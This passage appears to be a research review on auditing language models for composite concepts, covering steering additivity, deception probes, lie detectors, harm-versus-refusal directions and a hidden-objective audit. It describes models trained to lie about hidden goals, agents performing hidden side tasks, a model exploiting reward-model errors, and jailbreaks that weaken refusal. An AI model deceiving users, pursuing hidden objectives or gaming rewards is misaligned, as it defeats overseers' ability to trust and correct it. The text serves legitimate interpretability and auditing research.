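Ma and colleagues used 16 published latents in Llama 3.1 8B, each from a different layer. The latents tend to be active when the model answers correctly on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. They added 1,024 combinations of the latents' directions and measured accuracy on 1,400 questions. The effects of individual latents left 64% of the variance in accuracy unexplained, and including the effects of pairs reduced this to 39%. The rank correlation rose from 0.587 to 0.779. For law questions, however, including pairs lowered the correlation from 0.51 to 0.42.

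Several differences could explain why the residual is so much larger here. A direction added in an early layer changes the activations that later directions act on. Accuracy changes only when an answer flips, so effects that are too small to change it individually can change it when combined. Some of the 64% is probably fitting error, since the estimate was 78% in a smaller experiment that used half as many combinations for fitting.

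The best evidence for additive steering comes from Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*. They steered a model towards personality traits, and another model scored its answers from 0 to 100 for each trait:

| Steering towards | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |
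| Both, predicted by adding the effects | 88.2 | 45.4 | 11.2 |

Even the side effect on carelessness adds up. It arises mostly because the directions for "nervous" and "careless" overlap, with a cosine of 0.60.

This pair is a favourable case for additivity, though, because "inventive" and "nervous" are nearly perpendicular and the combined scores stay well below 100. The effect of a single direction isn't proportional to its strength. Adding the "nervous" direction once raised the nervousness score by 32.6 points, and adding it a second time raised it by another 51.2. For "careless", the first addition raised the score by 81.0 points and the second by only 12.4, since little room remained on the scale. The effects of two directions that promote the same trait therefore probably wouldn't add up.

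Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, tested traits closer to an auditor's concerns, including deception and sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement). They added up to three directions at once and had a model score each trait from 0 to 10. If the effects added, each trait should rise by about as much in combination as it does alone. Instead, the average rise per trait fell:

| Model | One trait | Two traits | Three traits |
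|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.26 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.60 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.35 |

The comparison isn't a clean test of additivity, because Ghasemi and colleagues chose a new steering strength for each combination, the highest that kept the answers coherent. The strength may simply have been lower for combinations. The researchers also note that a longer direction can dominate a shorter one in the sum, and that opposed directions partly cancel. In a related set of conversational tones, the directions for "concise" and "expert" had a cosine of −0.45, so adding one partly subtracts the other.

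Their own method turns the activation towards the combined traits without changing its length. In Llama 3.2 3B, it raised each trait by 2.56 points when applied alone, 2.27 in pairs and 1.83 in threes. Much of the loss under simple addition therefore seems to come from how the directions were added, rather than from the model being unable to show several traits at once.

However, removing the overlap between two directions does not guarantee that their effects add up. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) steered two models towards writing styles such as a formal tone or rhetorical questions. When they applied two directions in different layers, each at the strength that worked best alone, the average style score fell by 26.6 points out of 100 in Qwen 2.5 7B and by 18.9 in Llama 3.1 8B. When both directions belonged in the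 same layer, they also tried making the second perpendicular to the first, but the scores still fell by 28.5 and 15.7 points.

Many of the combined answers were also incoherent. Subbiah and colleagues had tuned each direction to keep coherence at 75 or above, but coherence averaged only 40.5 in Qwen and 47.7 in Llama when they applied two directions in different layers. Two changes that are each tolerable can together push an activation outside the range that later layers handle well. Style scores may then fall because the text is incoherent, even if the two styles are compatible.

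*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) cites other studies in which perpendicular directions still interfered with each other's effects and similarity between directions did not predict the results of steering well. The angles that helped Lu and colleagues predict failures on new combinations may therefore be a poor guide to how steering effects combine.

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how three models responded to cues about the user in a prompt, given separately and together. Two cues together changed the models' behaviour by about two-thirds of the sum of their separate effects. Effects can therefore fail to add up even when the features come from ordinary text, without the artificial changes to activations that steering makes.

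## Auditing a value-relevant concept built from parts

An auditor might want to check the claim that a model represents the concept "misleading a user without the user's agreement" and acts on it. The concept combines a relation (the assistant misled the user) with a negated condition (the user had not agreed). The condition matters because people sometimes ask an assistant to mislead them, for example by bluffing at poker. The auditor needs evidence both that the model represents the concept and that it uses the concept in decisions, because a model could do the first without the second.

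### Turning the claim into tests

Imagine that an assistant tells a user that a backup has finished, although its records show that the backup failed. The user has not agreed to false reports. The auditor trains a probe to detect scenarios like this one and then changes one part at a time:

| Change | Correct result | A pass suggests | A failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Negation:** the assistant truthfully reports the failure | Low reading | The probe detects more than the topic | It responds to any failed backup |
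| **Role swap:** the user gives the assistant the false report | Low reading | The reading depends on who misled whom | It responds to any false report |
| **Agreement:** the user had asked for false reports as a drill | Low reading | The reading depends on agreement | It responds to misleading alone |
| **New combination:** familiar kinds of misleading and agreement that never occurred together in training | Same accuracy as on familiar pairs | The probe handles the parts separately | It learned particular pairs |
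| **Intervention:** insert the activation for agreement into the original scenario | The model's decision changes | The model uses agreement | It doesn't, or the intervention missed |

The scenarios should describe events without words such as "misled" or "agreed", since a probe could just detect the words. The auditor also needs cases where the assistant wrongs the user in some other way, for example by deleting the backup. A probe for wrongdoing in general would pass the first three tests but give a high reading on these cases.

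To create new combinations, the auditor could pair each of three kinds of misleading (a false statement, a forged record and an omission) with each of three kinds of agreement (a drill, a game and a magic trick). Three of the nine pairs can be held back so that each kind still appears twice in the probe's training data. This controls what the probe has seen, but not what the model saw in its own training.

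Passing the agreement test does not show that the model has a feature for the whole combination. A probe that subtracts a reading for "agreed" from a reading for "misled" passes it too:

| Case | "Misled" minus "agreed" | Feature for the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Misled, no agreement | 1 | 1 |
| Misled, agreement | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, no agreement | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, agreement | −1 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.5 gives the right answer in all four cases in both columns. To tell the columns apart, the auditor can add the readings in the first and last rows and subtract the other two. The result is 0 if the activations simply add and 1 if there is a feature for the combination. The difference matters in extreme cases. If the activations add and an elaborate bluff that the user requested gives "misled" a strength of 2, subtracting 1 for agreement leaves 1, so the probe raises a false alarm.

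### Intervening in the right place

To test whether the model acts on the concept, the auditor must first choose a decision, such as whether the model sends the user a correction. Inserting the activation for agreement from the drill should make a correction less likely but should not change the model's answer to "Did the backup finish?" Inserting an unrelated activation should have little effect on the correction or the answer.

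The position where probes read a concept most accurately may be a poor source of directions for steering it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) studied Llama 3.1 70B in scenarios that gave it an incentive to deceive but did not tell it to. Probes reached 93.4% accuracy on the words of the answer, but only 53.0% on the last word position of the prompt (chance is 50%). Yet directions taken from that position steered the model best. One, from instructed deception, raised the average fabrication score from 6.2 to 84.8 out of 100.

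The best direction for detecting a concept can also differ from the best direction for changing the output. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment in 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, and the two best directions differed in 59 of them. An auditor who subtracts a probe's direction and sees no effect should therefore try other directions and positions before concluding that the model does not use the concept.

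### Reading a set of results

The results below are invented. The first four rows show the share of pairs in which the probe scores the original kind of scenario higher than the changed one, so chance is 50%. The last two rows show the share of decisions that change.

| Test (invented results) | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 97% | 95% | 96% |
| Role swap | 94% | 51% | 93% |
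| Agreement | 92% | 58% | 91% |
| New combinations | 90% | 56% | 88% |
| Insert agreement | 64% | 5% | 6% |
| Insert something unrelated | 4% | 4% | 5% |

The results for Model A support the claim for scenarios of this kind. But inserting agreement did not change the decision in 36% of cases, so the insertion was sometimes too weak or the decision sometimes depended on something else.

In Model B, the probe detects false reports but not who made them or whether the user had agreed. The auditor should retrain it on examples that include role swaps and agreements. If it still fails, a linear probe probably can't read the combination at that layer and position.

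Model C represents the combination, but the intervention gives no evidence that the model uses it. The auditor can check this by comparing the model's decisions in the drill and in the original scenario, without intervening in either. If the decisions differ as they should, agreement affects them through a route that the intervention missed. If they are the same, the model represents agreement but does not use it to decide.

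### Probes for deception

Deception probes are the most developed attempt to read a concept of this kind. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a linear probe on true statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. As Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the method ignores the last five tokens of each statement. The text that remains, such as "The blue whale is the", is not yet true or false, so the probe must rely on the effect of the instruction. The probe scored an AUROC above 0.96 on tests such as concealed insider trading, but probes of this type often flag fiction and role-play too.

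Such a probe fails the agreement test because someone who asks for a story has agreed to hear things that aren't true.

Natarajan and colleagues tested the same kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B with ten deception datasets, where its average AUROC was 0.689. They then trained probes with other pairs of instructions, many of them aimed at a specific kind of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. The best single probe averaged 0.721, and choosing the best specific probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. That last figure is optimistic because they chose each probe using its results on the test data. Probes trained directly on each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contained the information needed to detect deception, but the general probes missed much of it.

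Some probes detect whether the model is following instructions. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had models answer factual questions as an ordinary assistant and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. In the basic test, the true and false answers followed different prompts, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. In a harder version, both answers followed the character's prompt. A separate test used questions where the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

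| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same prompt | Correct answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest or dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
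| Simple facts, including instructions to answer wrongly (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The new probe's perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, since its training data deliberately broke the link between truth and obedience. Its score with the same prompt is better evidence, because its training data didn't include the characters. But these tests don't cover every fault. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests for misleading correlations, yet scored 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character's prompt.

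When a model plays a flat-earther, Von Klinski and colleagues count its answer as a lie if the ordinary assistant would contradict it. That makes sense for catching false information, but it gives the wrong result for the audit claim whenever the user asked for the character. Even their probe would therefore need a separate test for whether the user agreed to the role-play.

The strongest results come from more data and more powerful probes. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, labelled by whether the model stated something it believed to be false. They tested the probes on agents that carried out a hidden side task alongside the user's task. The best probes reached an AUROC of 98.7% on one set of tasks and 98.0% on another. The best language-model monitors, which were given the agents' actions but not their reasoning,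 reached 97.7% and 97.6%.

They also trained two models to deny having a particular hidden goal. Only one had the goal, so the same denial was a lie from that model and honest from the other. A probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.5%, although a reader could not tell them apart from the text alone.

But this probe is a small transformer that reads many layers and words, so it may combine information that the model itself keeps separate. The probe is useful for monitoring, but its success is weak evidence that the model represents the combination. Hollinsworth and colleagues also exclude deceptive intent and true but misleading statements. In the agent tests, the user had never asked for the side task, which comes close to "without agreement". But the comparison cases had no side task, so the tests don't show how a probe would respond to the same action with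 the user's approval.

### Building a lie detector from two parts

A model lies about its knowledge if it knows an answer and denies knowing it. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, tried to detect such lies by adding two directions, without training on any examples of real lies:

- **Persona:** the average activation while the model plays deceptive characters minus the average while it plays honest ones.
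- **Knowledge:** the average activation for questions the model can answer minus the average for questions nobody can answer. The same scripted denial, such as "I do not know the answer", follows every question.

A dataset of questions about hazardous topics shows why the parts need separate tests. Llama 3.3 70B denies knowing the answer in 125 of its 139 lies, so a rule that flags every denial would reach an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. To remove this shortcut, Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies that used exactly the same words. In this comparison, the persona directions did no better than random directions, so they had mainly been tracking the wording. The knowledge direction separated lies from honest denials in two of the four models and narrowly in a third.

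The knowledge direction may partly reflect the type of question, since a text classifier distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions 95% of the time. A replication with better-matched questions lowered this figure to 86%, and the new direction met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance.

The sum of the two directions was better at ranking lies than a conventional probe at the same layer in all four models, although both were close to chance in one model. The conventional probe did better on a separate collection of lies. With the threshold set to flag 1% of honest answers in each dataset, none of the six detectors compared caught half of the lies in any model. Composing the parts therefore works about as well as training a probe here, but neither is good enough for an audit that has to catch most lies.

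### Recognizing harm and refusing it

Research on harmful requests shows why the two halves of the audit claim need separate tests. If a model refuses a request for bomb instructions, the activation that leads to the refusal might represent harm or the decision to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished the two by examining cases where the model wrongly accepted harmful requests or refused harmless ones.

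At the last word of the request, these cases grouped by whether they were harmful. At the end of the full prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, they grouped by whether the model refused. Zhao and colleagues report that the cosine similarity between the harm and refusal directions in Llama 2 was only about 0.1.

Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the two differ. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harm direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A reader of their LessWrong post objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied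 that the refusal direction mainly produces words typical of a refusal, and may not represent declining as such. The objection affects how to interpret the refusal direction, but the harm direction still changed the model's judgement of whether the request was harmful.

A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) weaken the refusal signal while leaving the harm signal strong. A detector based on the harm signal in Qwen2 flagged 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for a separate safety model, Llama Guard 3. *HARC* (2026) tries to fix this by training models to link the harm and refusal directions.

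A model's refusals may also depend on only part of the moral information it represents. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) swapped parts of OLMo 3's activations between the two requests in each of 42 matched pairs. As the swapped part grew from a single harm direction to a wider range of moral content, the effect on the model's moral judgements kept growing, but the effect on refusals levelled off at about that of the harm direction. Removing the refusal direction lowered the refusal rate from 25% to zero but changed the moral judgement score by only 0.02. In such a model, a probe could detect missing consent perfectly even if consent had no effect on refusals. The result may not hold for other models, since refusals in Llama 3.1 8B did depend on broader moral content.

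### Moral concepts with changed parts

Few studies vary the agent, intention, consent or negation within a moral concept and also examine a model's activations. The closest studies usually change one part at a time.

Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli varied harm while keeping the agent's attitude fixed. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the agent knows that an action will have a side effect and doesn't care. People call the side effect more intentional when it is bad than when it is good, which psychologists call the Knobe effect. The models rated intention from 0 to 10:

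| | Harmful side effect | Beneficial side effect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, text prediction only | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B, text prediction only | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |

The human figures come from only 22 people, who rated 20 of the 80 scenarios, so the effect sizes are hard to compare. But the direction of the effect matters for any audit of "harmful and intended". If harm itself raises the rating for intention, the two parts are not independent, and an auditor can't assume that a scale for intention measured on harmless acts also applies to harmful ones.

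Replacing the fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with those of the original model nearly eliminated the difference. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that the bias is located in particular layers. But the replacement also discards everything the fine-tuned model computed in earlier layers, so it is weak evidence for an exact location.

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) asked whether components that look moral are specific to morality. They wrote pairs of phrases that differed morally, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". Other pairs differed in manners, prudence, taste or quality of evidence, and some only described good and bad things. After five people checked the categories, 227 pairs remained, and the researchers tested 14 models.

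The attention heads that most affected moral verdicts accounted for the same share of the effect on the other kinds of judgement (a ratio of 1.00). Disabling them removed about 23% of the difference between good and bad versions of moral pairs and 28% for the other norms. The models named the right norm for 81 to 92% of prompts, but they used much the same heads for every kind of judgement.

The SAE latents that seemed moral mostly responded to the word "morally". They fired 70 to 99% as strongly on "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as on moral phrases. Without the word, they fired on moral phrases at 1 to 33% of their usual strength. An auditor who labelled such a latent "immoral conduct" would miss misconduct that the text didn't discuss in moral terms. The study covers harm, honesty and consent, but each pair changes only one standard, so it doesn't test how a model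 combines them.

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) is closer to a test of new combinations. It trained probes in a small version of OLMo 2 to detect moral meaning that depends on several words together. On types of construction left out of training, the probes scored 0.848, compared with 0.598 for a classifier that used only which words occurred. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) crosses whether a text argues from rules or consequences with whether it permits or forbids the act. An audit of "misleading" and "agreement" needs the same kind of crossed design.

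### An audit for a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Anthropic, 2025) tested a complete audit. Reward models score a language model's answers during training, and some of their scores are wrong. Researchers trained a language model to aim for high scores even where the scores are wrong. The model learned about these errors from invented documents. One error was scoring recipes higher if they included chocolate. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

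The successful teams used SAE latents, searches of the training data and conversations with the model. The latents helped them connect the model's behaviour to training documents about flawed reward models. Since the same teams could search those documents directly, their success doesn't show how much the latents added. The audit also didn't test composition, because no team had to show that the model represented the objective by combining parts in a regular way.

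The latents were useful because the auditors didn't yet know what to look for. An auditor who starts with the claim about misleading users already knows the concept, so a probe might work better. Later evidence on auditing tools is mixed. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which methods that read a model's activations did not improve an AI agent's audits. *AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours.

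### Direct probes, composed parts or behaviour

Many researchers would train one probe on labelled examples of the whole concept, without considering how the model combines the parts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compares probes built on SAE latents with ordinary probes, and the results give little reason to prefer latents for a known concept. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) accepts such results but argues that SAEs are still valuable for finding concepts nobody has thought to label, such as an unsuspected bias in a model's decisions.

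An auditor using direct probes can't label every combination, and the failures above occurred where the training data left one out. Supporters can reply that broad data covers much of the gap. Hollinsworth and colleagues used mostly artificial conversations, yet their probes worked on agents doing long technical tasks. Ying and colleagues also succeeded with a probe trained on all kinds of truthfulness together. These results are a good argument for varied training data, but they don't help with a combination that the auditor never thought of.

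A regular rule for combining the parts would let an auditor work out what to expect for unlabelled combinations. But models depart from simple rules when they handle roles, negation and related concepts. Errors also accumulate. If three parts are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 86% of the time.

Even so, a composed detector can show which part is failing. Al Zami and colleagues found that their persona direction followed the wording while their knowledge direction did not, a difference that a single probe would have hidden. Composed parts are therefore useful for checking a direct probe. Cases where the two disagree are worth human review, and may include combinations missing from the probe's training data.

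A third group would judge a model by its behaviour or its explanations. They would accept a model that never misleads users without their agreement, however it represents the concept. Behavioural tests can also use realistic cases. But models' verdicts can change for irrelevant reasons. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that shifting the perspective of a scenario changed 21 to 27% of verdicts.

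A model's verdict can also stay the same when it should change. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a person who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. People rated this as fairly moral (2.56), but the rating fell to −0.32 when the person paid off debts before buying food for their children. GPT-4o mini, an older model, rated the two versions 3.70 and 3.81.

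More seriously, some lies cannot be detected from behaviour. Two models can give the same denial when only one of them is lying, and the lying model's explanation may be another lie. Defenders of behavioural methods can answer that activation-based tools have often done no better in practice. Al Zami and colleagues cite a study by Cooney and colleagues in which activation-based detectors did much worse on models trained to lie about beliefs they demonstrably held, while a language model that read their written reasoning still did well. Hollinsworth and colleagues later trained probes that worked in that setting. Written reasoning is useful only as long as models keep writing down the reasoning they actually use.
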